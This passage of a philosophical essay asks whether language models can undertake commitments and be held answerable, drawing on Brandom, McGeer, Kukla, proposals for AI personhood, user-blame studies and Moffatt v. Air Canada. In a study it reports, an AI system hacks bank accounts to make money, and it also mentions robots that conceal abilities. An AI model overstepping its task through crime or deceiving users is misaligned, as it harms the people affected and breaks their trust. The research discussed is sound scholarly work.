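Ben will object that an accurate record of Ana's claims is only a record, since Anscombe's detective could have kept a perfect record of the shopper without expecting anything of him. So it also matters what the model does next. Suppose that Ana ignores its question and asks for a plan for the weekend. If the plan assumes that the pass is valid, the model has forgotten the problem or never treated it as one. If the model writes that the plan can't count on the pass until she has checked it, the model is withholding an entitlement from her, which is a mild version of the festival ban.

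Refusals are harder to interpret. When van der Rijt and colleagues pressed Microsoft's Copilot for an offensive joke, it replied that jokes can lighten the mood but that their impact matters too, which sounds like a reproach. Fenoglio would say that such a reply comes from guardrails, which developers impose from outside to limit what reaches the user. Limiting output in this way doesn't require any disapproval of the user.

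A model might still hold a user responsible for breaking a rule that its developers wrote. A museum guard didn't write the rule against touching the vases, but he holds visitors responsible for breaking it. Unlike a lock, he responds according to what a visitor has done and why. He will let a conservator touch a vase once she has shown him her badge, and he will remember a boy who lied to him that morning. A model's refusal would be better evidence that it was holding a user responsible if the refusal depended in this way on what the user had said, and if a good explanation could change it.

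*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), by Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli, documents conventions that emerged among interacting language models. Fenoglio calls these conventions stabilized patterns, which become norms only if people take them up at some stage. He also says that an exchange between computers that no human ever reads has no communicative standing.

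Fenoglio has good reason to be cautious, because a convention can be just a regularity, and Brandom's gerrymandering argument shows that regularities don't amount to norms. But that argument doesn't support his view that *human* uptake is what is missing. Brandom's villagers had their norm about the hut without outsiders interpreting and approving their behaviour. If models treated some of one another's moves as wrong, he would have to explain why their responses didn't count until someone from another community noticed them.

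Researchers could investigate whether language models hold one another responsible by letting a group of them settle on a convention, then adding a newcomer that breaks it. The others might simply adapt, as people step aside for someone walking on the wrong side of the path, or they might object. If they objected, the researchers could check whether they objected less to a newcomer that hadn't known about the convention, and whether any of them ever objected to an unfair objection. Objecting to an unfair objection would be the most significant result, because the models would then be judging one another's objections and not just producing them.

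Some developers already train a model to criticize and revise its own answers according to written principles. Fleig-Goldstein compares this method, called Constitutional AI, to a conscience. But the model's assessments resemble the ratings that people give during training. A person or model can grade an answer as breaking a principle without demanding anything of the model that produced it.

### Can evidence settle it?

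Even if a model passed every one of these tests, a critic like Sambrotta would still say that it only simulated holding Ana responsible. Experiments on a model's internal activity could help answer part of this criticism. In a 2025 study reported by Fenoglio, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey inserted representations of known concepts into models' internal activity and measured how this changed what the models reported about their own states. He found limited and highly unreliable introspective awareness. Researchers might use a similar method to look for an internal record of Ana's claim about the pass. If they altered the record and the model no longer objected, this would show that its objection depended on what it had recorded about her, and not just on the fact that such questions often follow such messages.

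Fenoglio's answer to Lindsey's result would apply here too. He says that experiments of this kind reveal causes, and that a system can report reliably on its own workings even if nobody can hold it to the report. He is right, but the same is true of the guide. A scan that found where his brain stores what Ana said wouldn't show that he was entitled to object. Nobody asks for a scan because everyone already accepts that he is entitled to object.

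The arguments leave very different amounts of room for evidence.

| Whose argument | Premise that carries it | What would count against the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Fenoglio | People give models no position in a practice of mutual assessment | Nothing that a model does; a change in human institutions might |
| Almotahari | Ana would owe cooperation to anything that spoke cooperatively with her | A cooperative speaker to whom she owed nothing |
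| Van der Rijt and colleagues | Chatbots can't respond to moral reasons | A chatbot that did respond to them, though they don't say how anyone could tell |
| Fleig-Goldstein | Persisting well as constraints change is enough for commitment | A system that persisted without being committed, though he accepts the toaster |
| Leighton | Coordination, inference and correction are enough for taking part | Something about linguistic practice that this core can't explain |

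Almotahari also says that if the models themselves became vulnerable in the way that entitles people to discursive respect, his reasoning would instead support the claim that they can cooperate.

Fenoglio writes that his criterion excludes behavioural evidence "by design rather than by evasion," and the retired teacher's case shows why that is reasonable for a criterion based on position. Talking well about the vases doesn't give her the position. But a museum deciding whether to appoint her ought to consider how well she talks, and if it turns her down she can ask for a reason. The slaveowner who kept another man's savings could have said, correctly, that the law gave an enslaved person no position from which to complain. What the man could understand, promise and demand didn't change the law, but it was part of what made the law wrong. This doesn't show that language models are like him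 in any respect. But anyone who uses a positional criterion has to be able to explain why it includes some candidates and excludes others, and the explanation will usually concern what the candidates can do. So the model's question about the pass can be a small piece of evidence about whether it should have a position, even if asking the question can't give it one.

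## Can a status be conferred on something from one side?

A baby has a name and a nationality before she can recognize anybody, and a company becomes a legal person when a registrar enters it on a list. Neither case meets Hegel's requirement that recognition be mutual. If people can confer a status on babies and companies from one side, Ana might be able to make the model committed by treating it as committed.

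### Talking to a baby

Parents answer their children long before the children can talk. A mother hears "muh," says "More milk? Here you are," and pours it. *Child-directed Listening* (2021) examines the listener's side of such exchanges by testing how well language models can predict which words adults will hear in children's early speech. A child's word counts as a success only if the transcript marks nothing in the same utterance as unintelligible, so whether she has said something depends partly on what someone else hears.

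In one transcript, a mother asks whether her child wants beans in her eggs, and the child says no. If the child then ate the beans, her mother wouldn't accuse her of breaking her word, but she would probably correct her for calling a cat a dog. Parents treat early words as claims when they are teaching, but usually not when they are assigning blame. If every attribution of a commitment counted in full, toddlers would break many commitments every day.

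Parents don't commit the toddler to anything by talking to her this way, but they help her become someone who can commit herself. Victoria McGeer's *Scaffolding Agency* (2018) calls such treatment *proleptic*, meaning that it helps to bring about what it takes for granted. McGeer is writing about moral responsibility, in adults as well as children. She starts from P. F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), which approached responsibility through the emotions with which people hold one another responsible, such as resentment, gratitude and guilt. She asks how anyone could deserve resentment for ignoring a good reason. Blaming someone seems unfair if he couldn't have responded to the reason, and if he could have but by chance didn't, his failure looks like bad luck.

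She answers that responding to reasons is a skill, like speaking a foreign language. People have it to different degrees, and it fades without practice. Moral reasons mostly concern how we should treat one another, so the practice has to come from other people. Suppose a guide snaps at a visitor and she tells him he was rude. He may feel sorry and resolve to be more patient, and if she forgives him, he will be more confident that he can be. Or he may answer that she had interrupted him three times, and they will have to work out who should apologize. Either way, at least one of them gets better at noticing such reasons. By saying "You could have done otherwise," the visitor also encourages the guide, because she implies that he has the ability and so helps to make it true.

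McGeer requires only one thing of the guide himself, that he be susceptible to this kind of pressure, "experienced as a form of moral address." This still excludes a good deal. A teddy bear, for example, won't improve when a child scolds it, even if she uses the words her father uses to scold her.

### Being called into a role

Kukla (2018), in *Slurs, Interpellation, and Ideology*, describes a similar process that doesn't depend on anyone's good intentions. Louis Althusser called it *interpellation*: addressing someone in a way that recruits her into a social role. When a teacher takes attendance, each student has to say something like "Here!" A student who says "Hey, how's it going?" has responded as if to a greeting. By answering properly, she acts as a student and accepts the teacher's authority to call on her.

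Kukla uses the phrase "constitutive misrecognition" for cases where treating someone as having a status helps give her that status. On a child's first morning at school, the teacher addresses her as if she were already a student, though she hardly is one yet, and by answering she becomes slightly more of one. After enough mornings she talks, dresses and spends her time as students do, without thinking about it. This works only if the caller has enough authority to make a claim on the person called, and that person recognizes herself in the call.

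A call can succeed in putting someone in a role without being justified. A driver who hears a siren behind him pulls over and feels like a suspect, even if he has done nothing wrong. Kukla's main topic is slurs, which push people into degrading roles and can do so even if nobody intends it. So even if users talked models into the role of speakers who owe explanations, we would still have to ask whether users should have done so.

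### Causing a status and constituting one

Kukla distinguishes being enrolled at a school from having the identity of a student. A child is enrolled as soon as someone writes her name in the school's register, even if she hasn't attended a lesson. Morning roll calls gradually give her the identity of a student. We can say that the entry *constitutes* her enrollment, because being enrolled consists in being on the register, while the roll calls *cause* her later identity. Parents who answer a baby's babbling also cause a later status, because they help her become able to make claims, but this doesn't show that she is already making them.

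The two are harder to separate while the child is growing up. Kukla (2002), in *The ontology and temporality of conscience*, argues that no literal, chronological account can explain how norms first come to bind anyone. We can only look back and find that they already did. Parents may know that their daughter now understands promises, but they couldn't say which promise was her first. McGeer's account also implies that the treatment matters in adulthood too, since adults would lose the skill without other people's complaints and forgiveness.

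During Ana's ten-minute conversation with the model, her complaints affect it, because it produces each reply from the conversation so far. The conversation might even contain all of McGeer's stages: Ana objects, the model says it is sorry and promises to be more careful, and she forgives it. But the last stage is supposed to lead to doing better in future, and her complaint usually has no effect once the chat is over. A system that remembered her complaint the next week would be more likely to learn from it.

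Developers could later train the model on Ana's complaint, but whether it then met McGeer's condition would depend on what "experienced" means. McGeer guesses that human emotional sensitivities play a very important part in the full explanation, and if she is right, a system without feelings probably fails the condition. On a less demanding reading, the model would only need to treat a complaint as a demand that might or might not be fair, and respond differently in the two cases. Researchers could test for this, but one user couldn't produce it in ten minutes.

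Ana also could not constitute a present status in ten minutes, at least on Kukla's conditions, because no practice gives a single user the authority that a teacher has when calling the register. The developers are better candidates. Before Ana types anything, they have trained the model on many examples to reply in the role of an assistant, and it responds to "you" and speaks of itself as "I." If anyone has called the model into a role, the developers have.

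### Ships, rivers and companies

Registers can also give a status to things that nobody could teach. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, argue that all personhood is a status of this general kind. They describe it as a bundle of obligations, both those the person owes and those owed to it, which a community assigns because doing so is useful. They borrow the idea from Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources. She and Edella Schlager showed that ownership can be divided into separate rights, so that someone may be allowed to use land but not to sell it. Leibo and colleagues want to divide personhood in the same way and give an AI system only the parts that solve a problem, for example "sanctionability without suffrage."

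The bundle also needs an *address*, so that people can find the thing, communicate with it and impose consequences on it. A human has a body and a name, and a company has an entry in a register and a head office.

One of their precedents is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and hear a lawsuit against it. Ships can do enormous damage, and their owners may live abroad or hide behind shell companies. If no owner turns up to defend the ship, the court can sell it, or its cargo, to pay the claim, without anyone supposing that the ship feels guilty.

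The Whanganui River in New Zealand became a legal person in 2017, after more than a century of struggle. The local Māori people regard it as an ancestor, and the law recognizes it as a living whole. The status is meant to protect the river. In Māori legal thought the arrangement is reciprocal, though it looks one-sided, because the river has already made the people who they are and they are returning what they owe.

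Leibo and colleagues want to apply the ship's example to AI agents that have no owner. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, carries on for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone, leaving no one to sue. They suggest the law could treat the agent itself as the defendant. A court could seize its funds or "arrest" its software. Agents might have to register before they could do business, and those that caused harm could lose their registration. Such penalties might deter other agents, satisfy the victims' wish for justice, and correct a faulty system or take it out of use. They would work only if the agent couldn't escape them by copying itself under a new name, much as dishonest directors close one company and open another.

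Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system a position in a normative practice. Compulsory registration might provide part of that position, since the agent could then face sanctions and lose permissions. But he also requires that participants in the practice assess one another, which registration alone cannot bring about.

Companies seem to be the best precedent for conferring duties by declaration. Once a museum is registered as a company, it must pay its taxes and honour its contracts, and its officers do this on its behalf. The director signs an agreement with a roofer in the museum's name, and if the bill is too high, someone in the accounts office writes to dispute it. The law creates the museum's status by declaration, but the people who carry out its duties already recognize others and are recognized by them. If every officer resigned and nobody replaced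 them, the museum would still owe the roofer money, but no one could acknowledge or dispute the debt for it.

| Thing | What people confer on it | Who has to act as a result | Who can answer a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn baby | A name, a nationality, protection | Her parents and the state | Her parents |
| River | Legal personhood, mainly for its protection | The people who use it and look after it | Its guardians |
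| Ship | Liability to arrest and sale | The owners, if they want it back | The owners |
| Company | Legal personhood, with rights and duties | Its officers | Its officers |
| Ownerless AI agent | Registration and funds that a court can seize | The court, and whoever deals with the agent | Perhaps the agent, otherwise nobody |

In the first two rows, people have in effect placed duties on themselves, which they can do without anyone's cooperation. This kind of status is the easiest to confer from one side. Ana instead wants a status that requires something of the model.

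### Standing that comes from relationships

The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel have developed a relational account of moral standing, which concerns what people owe to machines and other things. They argue that moral standing arises within the relationships in which we encounter a thing, and they question the usual view that we should first find out what the thing is like, for example whether it can suffer, and then decide how to treat it.

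Leibo and colleagues retell an example from Gunkel about American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan who became attached to the Packbots, robots that accompanied their units. The soldiers named the robots, gave them battlefield promotions, mourned them and sometimes risked their lives for them, though they knew the robots couldn't suffer. Gunkel suggests that the soldiers were protecting the social world they and the robot had made together, much as Kant thought we should treat animals well for the sake of our duties to human beings.

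Philosophers who base moral standing on the capacity to suffer, as Peter Singer does, can object that a hen in a factory farm has no relationship with anyone who cares about her, and that she needs protection all the more because of this. A defender of the relational view can answer that farmers and shoppers do have a relationship with her, though a bad one. But the defender then has to explain what makes it bad, and the obvious explanation is her suffering.

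Relationships are also easy to manufacture. Designers largely control how human an AI system seems, and Leibo and colleagues point out that companies make money by making it seem more human. Citing the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, they warn that such designs create appearances of vulnerability or intimacy that people will then quarrel over. If moral standing came simply from attachment, a company could increase its product's standing by giving it a better voice.

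Even if the relational account is right, it doesn't help Ana much. The promoted robot had a rank, but no officer could have court-martialled it for disobedience. If Ana grew attached to the model, she might come to owe it something, but it still wouldn't owe her an explanation.

### Bearing a burden and undertaking a commitment

Calling both the ship and the guide "responsible" hides a difference between them. People make something the *target of a burden* when they arrange for it to bear a loss, and it doesn't have to do anything. A court can sell a ship, for example, even though the ship has promised nothing. The guide *undertakes a commitment* by his own act, and he can then defend his claim or take it back.

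Conscription is a hard case for this distinction. Unlike the recruit who took the queen's shilling, a conscript may have done nothing before the army calls him up. The state imposes a duty on him from one side, yet the duty is real, and he may be at fault if he hides. So someone can become bound without undertaking anything. But like the recruit, the conscript could already understand orders, so the state could impose a duty on him and not merely a burden. When governments requisition ships in wartime, the duty to hand them over falls on the owners, not the ships.

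Roman law has an example of the opposite case, a commitment without the matching burden. A slaveowner could give an enslaved man a fund, called a *peculium*, to do business with, and was liable only up to its value. Leibo and colleagues mention the *peculium* as a model for requiring AI agents to hold capital or insurance. A slave who agreed to deliver oil by the end of the month had made the promise himself, even though the law determined who would pay if the oil didn't arrive.

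A sceptic about norms might say that the distinction is only one of degree, because being committed is just being open to complaints and penalties, so a thing with enough burdens has commitments too. But the two cases differ in who can stop the penalty, and how. The guide can stop Ana's complaint by giving a good reason. The ship's owners can stop the sale by coming to court, but nothing the ship itself does would count as an answer.

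This test gives a less clear result for the AI agents that Leibo and colleagues have in mind. They suggest, among other things, a "Chartered Autonomous Entity" with rights to continue existing, own property and make contracts, and with duties that include keeping to its mandate and being transparent. Such an agent would negotiate terms and reply to customers' complaints itself. It would have no officers to do this in its name, so if the agent does not undertake its own contracts, nobody does.

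Leibo and colleagues think that an AI system's refusal counts as reasonable if a community has adopted norms for treating its replies as valid moves in an argument. But people couldn't usefully adopt such norms for a coin. In one of their examples, a woman leaves behind a "generative ghost," an AI system trained on her personal records, and names it in her will as executor. They say that what matters is whether the ghost is faithful to her values, consistent, competent with money and hard to manipulate, not whether it is conscious. They may be right about consciousness, but the other four qualities are facts about the ghost, and her family can't bring them about by agreeing to treat it as an executor. The community may choose which rights and duties to bundle into a status, but some bundles will work only for a system that can do certain things.

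In 2025 the government of Albania said it had appointed an AI agent as minister for public procurement, as part of a campaign against corruption. A government can give a title to anything, but when a company that has lost a contract asks why, somebody has to be able to defend the decision or reverse it. If officials do this, the agent is in the museum's position. If the agent does it well enough that the officials have nothing to add, there is a much stronger case that it has undertaken a commitment, and that case no longer rests on the appointment.

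### A status that is cheap but useful

A conferred status can be useful even if it corresponds to nothing in the thing that receives it. Arresting a ship deceives nobody, because everyone involved knows it is a way to get a debt paid. Similarly, if a registered AI agent with money in its account sent Ana to a closed museum, she might recover her train fare from the agent without anyone deciding whether it had made a claim.

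But the approach works better for some questions than for others. McGeer contrasts two ways a category can be connected with people's responses. What is fashionable depends entirely on the norms of those who set the fashion, so if the editor of *Vogue* and her colleagues approve of white knee socks with Bermuda shorts, they can't all be wrong that the combination is fashionable. Redness, by contrast, is something we notice only because of the eyes we have, but a tomato is red anyway, and everyone might misjudge the colour of something in odd lighting. On Leibo and colleagues' view, personhood is like fashion in this respect. As a guiding principle, they reject any theory on which most people are irrational or immoral.

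They also mention that Aristotle thought neither women nor slaves capable of taking part in the political life of the city. Their principle makes it awkward to say that his city was wrong about this. They can reply that we may always criticize one set of norms by means of another, and that reformers have often done so from inside their own society. Even so, the people the city excluded could have complained of more than an inconvenient arrangement, because the citizens were mistaken about what those people could do. The principle does no harm where there is nothing to be mistaken about, as with the ship. But Ana and Ben disagree about whether the model can be answerable, and a vote on the most convenient arrangement wouldn't show which of them is right.

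A status that is easy to confer may also be too convenient for the people behind the machine. Under the Roman arrangement, the fund protected the slaveowner as well as providing for creditors. Leibo and colleagues propose to treat an agent as the defendant when no owner can be found, but a rule like that rewards owners for being hard to find. They think requiring an owner or guardian for every agent is not enough, because owners die or hide. That is true, but it doesn't follow that a victim should recover no more than the agent's account holds if the owner later turns up.

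Leibo and colleagues also warn that designers can use *dark patterns*, interfaces that exploit people's social habits to get them to act against their own interests. A companion chatbot that remembers birthdays, keeps a stable personality and says it needs to rest can make a user feel obliged to it. Some people who regard a chatbot as a romantic partner already have reason to campaign for companies to keep old models running, because the partner they know depends on both a particular model and the record of their conversations. For a court, by contrast, the "person" would be the whole operation, including the software, the registration and the money.

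If Ana heard that her chatbot had become a legal person, she might wrongly conclude that the law had settled her dispute with Ben in her favor. Even if she then sued over the wasted trip and won a share of the agent's money, she wouldn't know whether anything in the agent could tell her why it had said Monday.

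## What attitudes do users actually take toward AI systems?

Ana and Ben are invented, and real users may resemble neither of them. This matters on Brandom's theory because if nobody holds language models to what they say, the models have no commitments, however well they reason. A particular commitment can exist without anyone noticing it, like the guide's commitment about Easter Monday, but only because people have a practice of holding guides to what they say. Psychologists and computer scientists have begun to collect evidence about what users do, though not to test Brandom's theory.

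### What would count as holding a model to its word

Suppose a model tells a user that a museum is open on Monday, and she finds it locked. She might treat the model like a human guide by asking for its reasons, resenting the contradiction between its replies, expecting it to correct the mistake, and no longer taking its word. But people do similar things without attributing commitments. They might ask a model for its reasons to get more information. They also resent cars that won't start, reword searches to get better results, and trust a barometer less after a bad reading.

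What she does next is better evidence of her attitude. Suppose she rereads the reply and finds the words "Mondays in August." If she was holding the model to its word, her complaint was unfair and she has a reason to take it back, whereas a driver who kicks his car and then notices that the tank is empty has nothing to take back. Or suppose she can click a button to replace the reply with a new one. A correct new reply is enough if she only wants the right opening hours. But if she was holding the model to its claim, the new reply doesn't undo the first, just as a guide can't undo what he told a visitor by starting the tour again.

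How users respond to excuses is another test of their attitudes. If the model replied that it had used last summer's timetable, Ben would ask how likely another mistake is. Ana would also ask whether the explanation excuses this one, and she could accept the excuse while still expecting more mistakes.

The user could also complain to the company that runs the chatbot. A passenger who writes to a railway about a misprinted timetable blames the railway, not the timetable. But a museum visitor can complain about a guide both to him and to the museum, so a user who complains to the company may also hold the model to a commitment.

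### A robot that lies in a story

Psychologists often study blame with *vignettes*, short stories followed by questions. In an early experiment of this kind, *Can a Robot Lie?* (Kneer, 2021), 333 people in the United States read about Ken, a hotel receptionist who thinks the manager is in her office but tells a guest she is out. Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, others that he was an advanced robot able to make its own decisions. In some versions the manager was in her office. In others she had just left the hotel, so Ken's statement was accidentally true.

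When the statement was false, 92 per cent of participants said that Ken had lied, whether he was a man or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75 per cent said the man had lied and 64 per cent said the robot had, a difference that could be due to chance. On a seven-point scale, participants blamed the robot about as much as the man.

These answers don't show that most people already treat machines as Ana does, because the story itself said that Ken "thinks" the manager is in, even when Ken was a robot. A reader of Aesop will agree that the fox deceives the crow, but her answer shows nothing about how she deals with foxes. Kneer reports that in related experiments most people declined to put "knowledge" in scare quotes when they ascribed it to an artificial agent, so they don't seem to have been speaking metaphorically. That doesn't rule out the comparison with Aesop, because in the fable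 the fox literally knows that the crow has cheese.

Lying also mainly concerns what a speaker thinks and intends, and Ben can ascribe thoughts and intentions without holding anybody to anything. Blame is closer to what Ana does, but the participants couldn't ask Ken for a reason, hear him apologize or decide whether to believe him next time. They showed their attitude by choosing a number rather than by acting, as Brandom's villagers did when they beat intruders. Because Kneer changed only a few words about Ken in the vignette, he could see what difference they made. But he measured judgements about an imagined case, and people may behave quite differently toward a real machine.

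Resentment would be better evidence than a blame score. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* reports that users who discover that a robot has concealed an ability could feel "betrayed," which is how people feel about someone who owed them honesty. But that paper's experiment also used stories. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* reports that each of the 498 participants read one of three stories and rated, among other things, how deceptive and how justified the robot's behaviour was.

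Kneer didn't ask whether Ken had promised anything. His later work suggests that people don't always judge machines and human beings alike. *NIHAI*, a summary by the European research network HERA of a project Kneer leads, describes a 2025 paper in which he and Viehoff found that people were more likely to want an AI system than a human being to choose a fair option even if it did less good overall. The project's researchers were still preparing experiments on the norms people apply to assertions by chatbots and by humans, which would bear directly on Ana's case.

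### Dividing the blame

When something goes wrong, people can blame the AI system, its user, its developer or all of them. Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso (2025), in *Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems*, asked 321 people about decisions that a person and an AI system had made together. They varied whether the result was good or bad, and whether participants took the role of the person acting or of an observer. Overall, participants were more likely to assign the larger share of responsibility to the AI system.

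*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with British and American participants, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. In the basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money, which it does by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much blame the user and the AI each deserved. The second and third experiments varied who decided what, and produced these averages.

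| Story | Blame for the AI system | Blame for the person |
|---|---|---|
| The person orders the hacking and the AI carries it out | 47 | 87 |
| The person asks for money and the AI decides to hack | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chooses both the aim and the hacking | 73 | 49 |
| The AI orders the hacking and the person carries it out | 57 | 87 |
| The AI asks for money and the person decides to hack | 26 | 94 |

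Blame depended mostly on the decision to hack. But participants blamed a person who made that decision more than an AI system that made the same one (94 against 74), which is hard to reconcile with the equal scores for the two Kens. When a person and an AI system both took part in the crime, participants blamed the person more, whether he had given the order or obeyed it.

People who say they blame an AI system might mean the company behind it. If so, they should blame the system less once the story mentions the company. In their fourth experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer that had either skipped its security tests or ignored the results. Ratings of the user fell, but ratings of the AI system hardly changed. This is fairly good evidence that participants weren't using "the AI" as shorthand for its maker.

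The blame ratings are weaker evidence that participants held the system responsible in Brandom's sense. In the last experiment, the story divided the system into a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants gave the language model 70 for blame and the tool 79, although hardly anyone would demand an explanation from the tool. These scores were also within two points of participants' ratings of how far each component had *caused* the loss. Some participants may have meant only that the software caused the loss, as when farmers blame the weather for a bad harvest.

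"Responsible" is ambiguous in the same way. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of bail decisions, found that people blamed AI and human advisers to a similar degree. It distinguished blame from a group of meanings related to tasks, obligations and authority. Ana needs the model to have an obligation, and equal blame doesn't show that it has one.

### What users do in real conversations

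*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions between programmers and coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code on request. Programmers interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns and pushed back in another 45.7 per cent, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. These programmers had real work at stake. But they had all chosen to publish their sessions, and language models labelled the data, after the researchers had tested the models against human judgements.

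The labels also don't separate Ana from Ben. A programmer who writes "The tests still fail" may just be reporting what he sees, while one who writes "You said the tests passed" is more likely to be holding the agent to its word. Both messages could be labeled as reporting a failure.

Some methods would miss Ana. The keyword search in *PersonaForge* (2026) identifies users' corrections by expressions such as "wrong," "try again" and "fix." It would count "Fix the heading" as a correction, but probably not "You told me it was open on Mondays. Why?"

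In many messages that look like complaints, users are clarifying their own words. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), one category covers messages in which students reword a request that ChatGPT has misread, typically beginning with "I mean" or "no I meant." A student who writes this is amending her own request, so there is nothing to hold ChatGPT responsible for.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) reports how often users object to what an assistant says. When the assistant disagreed with them, users pushed back 19.3 per cent of the time if it was right and 23.8 per cent if it was wrong. When it agreed with them, they pushed back 7.2 per cent of the time if their shared position was right and 12.2 per cent if it was wrong. The rate was therefore about twelve points higher when the assistant disagreed with users, and about five points higher when it was wrong.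 A language model judged who was right, and the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory. A scorekeeper would also object mainly to claims she disagrees with, since she can only judge by what she herself believes. But so would people who simply dislike being contradicted, and the figures don't separate out users who objected because the assistant had contradicted itself.

Researchers can't easily fill this gap by having a program play the user. In the same study, the simulated user objected mostly to errors, even when the assistant was agreeing with it, whereas the real users did not object to most such errors.

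Before a set of tasks in *Mutable Transcripts* (2026), 94.1 per cent of participants said they usually corrected mistakes in a chat by sending a follow-up message, and 23.5 per cent said they restarted the conversation. These percentages would fit a sample of only 17 people. After the tasks, 88.2 per cent said they would use a feature for editing the conversation history. A visitor can't edit what a guide has said, and if she could, she would lose the claim she wanted to hold him to. The participants may have wanted to edit only their own messages, though, since the question also covered refining what they had typed.

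Users' silence is hard to interpret too. Interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026) found that inexperienced users commonly abandoned a conversation when it went wrong. One hadn't known they could give feedback, and another said of ChatGPT, "It never asked me to." Someone who walks away from a bad guide may still think the guide owes them an apology, but a log of the conversation wouldn't show it. Another participant complained that the AI sometimes agrees "even when I'm wrong," whereas a person would object. This participant wanted the system to do some of the scorekeeping, which is closer to what Hegel asked for than anything in the vignettes.

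### Playing along

A user who scolds a chatbot may only be playing, whether or not the chatbot's own speech is a kind of fiction. In *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, Peters (2026) lists ten attitudes that people who say "ChatGPT is conscious" might have, from a marketing department's pretence to delusion. He thinks much of his discussion also applies to other human qualities people ascribe to AI.

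One of the ten is *conformist affirmation*, in which people give the answer that seems expected of them in a survey. This may explain some of the blame in the vignettes, since asking how much blame Ken deserves suggests that he deserves some. In *imaginative affirmation*, people treat a claim as true only while they enjoy the make-believe, as they do with cartoon characters. In *acceptance*, they reason from a claim without judging that it is true, as scientists do when they use Newton's mechanics.

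Acceptance is the attitude hardest to distinguish from Ana's. A user may notice that she gets better answers when she objects to contradictions, and make a policy of objecting. Like Ana, she will demand reasons and expect corrections. But she will stop as soon as rewording the question works better, and she won't feel that the model has left anything unanswered. Ana would feel this, just as she would if she ran out of time to argue with a guide.

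According to Peters, how seriously someone takes a claim depends on whether she reasons from it and how firmly she holds it against contrary evidence. Both tests apply to the claim that the model is committed to Monday opening. A child who tells off her teddy bear for eating the biscuits doesn't look for crumbs on its fur. If Ana is only pretending in the same way, she will stop when she has to decide whether to buy a train ticket. If she is serious, she may put off buying the ticket until the model has settled which of its claims it stands by. She may also tell Ben that it has taken one of them back, and expect him to treat this as news.

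Suppose a user who complains to an AI system learns that her complaint has no effect once she closes the chat window. If learning this makes her stop complaining, she was probably serious before, because people who are only playing already know such things and don't mind.

A user who says "I know it's only a machine" may still be sincere when she treats it as committed. *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* discusses people who know that a machine isn't alive but still hesitate to hurt it, and argues that this suspension of disbelief isn't always willing. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe research on *sociomorphing*, in which people perceive social abilities in a thing without thinking of it as human. So a user could sincerely deny that a model has a mind like hers and still hold it to its word, as she does with her bank.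 If her behaviour conflicts with her opinion about machines, Brandom's theory gives more weight to her behaviour.

### When attitudes are mixed or unstable

People's attitudes toward AI systems also change easily. Companies often say their products can "understand" and "explain," and *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) reports that such language affects how much responsibility people assign to the systems and their makers. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that short videos presenting language models as companions changed which mental capacities viewers attributed to them, and a follow-up study with 604 participants replicated the result.

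If any attribution could create a commitment, a company could change its model's commitments with a short video. If only proper attributions count, the video can't do this, but it makes it harder to find out which attributions are proper. In a settled practice, people correct one another's attributions. For example, one visitor might tell another that he has no complaint against the guide, who said only that the museum was "usually" open. Users might correct one another about chatbots too, for instance by pointing out that a friend can't hold a model to a line in a story she asked it to write. The experiments and logs described here don't show whether they do, because they record only individuals' answers and conversations. If users never correct one another, there may be many people like Ana but no shared practice of keeping score on models.

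Attitudes could also vary systematically. Programmers might hold coding agents to reports such as "All tests pass," while nobody holds a chatbot to a promise to remember a birthday. The stakes may matter too. In PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, a researcher named Zhang conjectures that people may expect "a sense of accountability" from a chatbot that recommends a painful trade-off. On Brandom's theory, a system could have some kinds of commitment and lack others, as a child can owe an apology before she can owe a mortgage payment.

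Users whose own attitudes conflict are the hardest to interpret. In a study of driving, participants held AI assistants partly responsible for successes and failures. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* reports that they did not do so with a navigation instrument that used no AI. But according to PsyPost's *Held responsible yet mere tools* (2023), they still regarded the assistants as tools. Perhaps by "responsible" they meant only that an assistant had helped to cause the outcome, in which case their answers are consistent. If they meant more, they made two conflicting claims and lost their entitlement to both. Such a user can't yet justify holding the assistant responsible, and others could fairly ask which claim she stands by.

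## Who is answerable for what a chatbot says?

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare by sending in a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite policy. Moffatt bought full-price tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, sent in the form within a week, and kept asking for the difference through the winter. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words," and the airline offered a $200 coupon but no refund.

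Moffatt then took the airline to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, Canada. According to the decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives," including the chatbot, but didn't say why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission." He found that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

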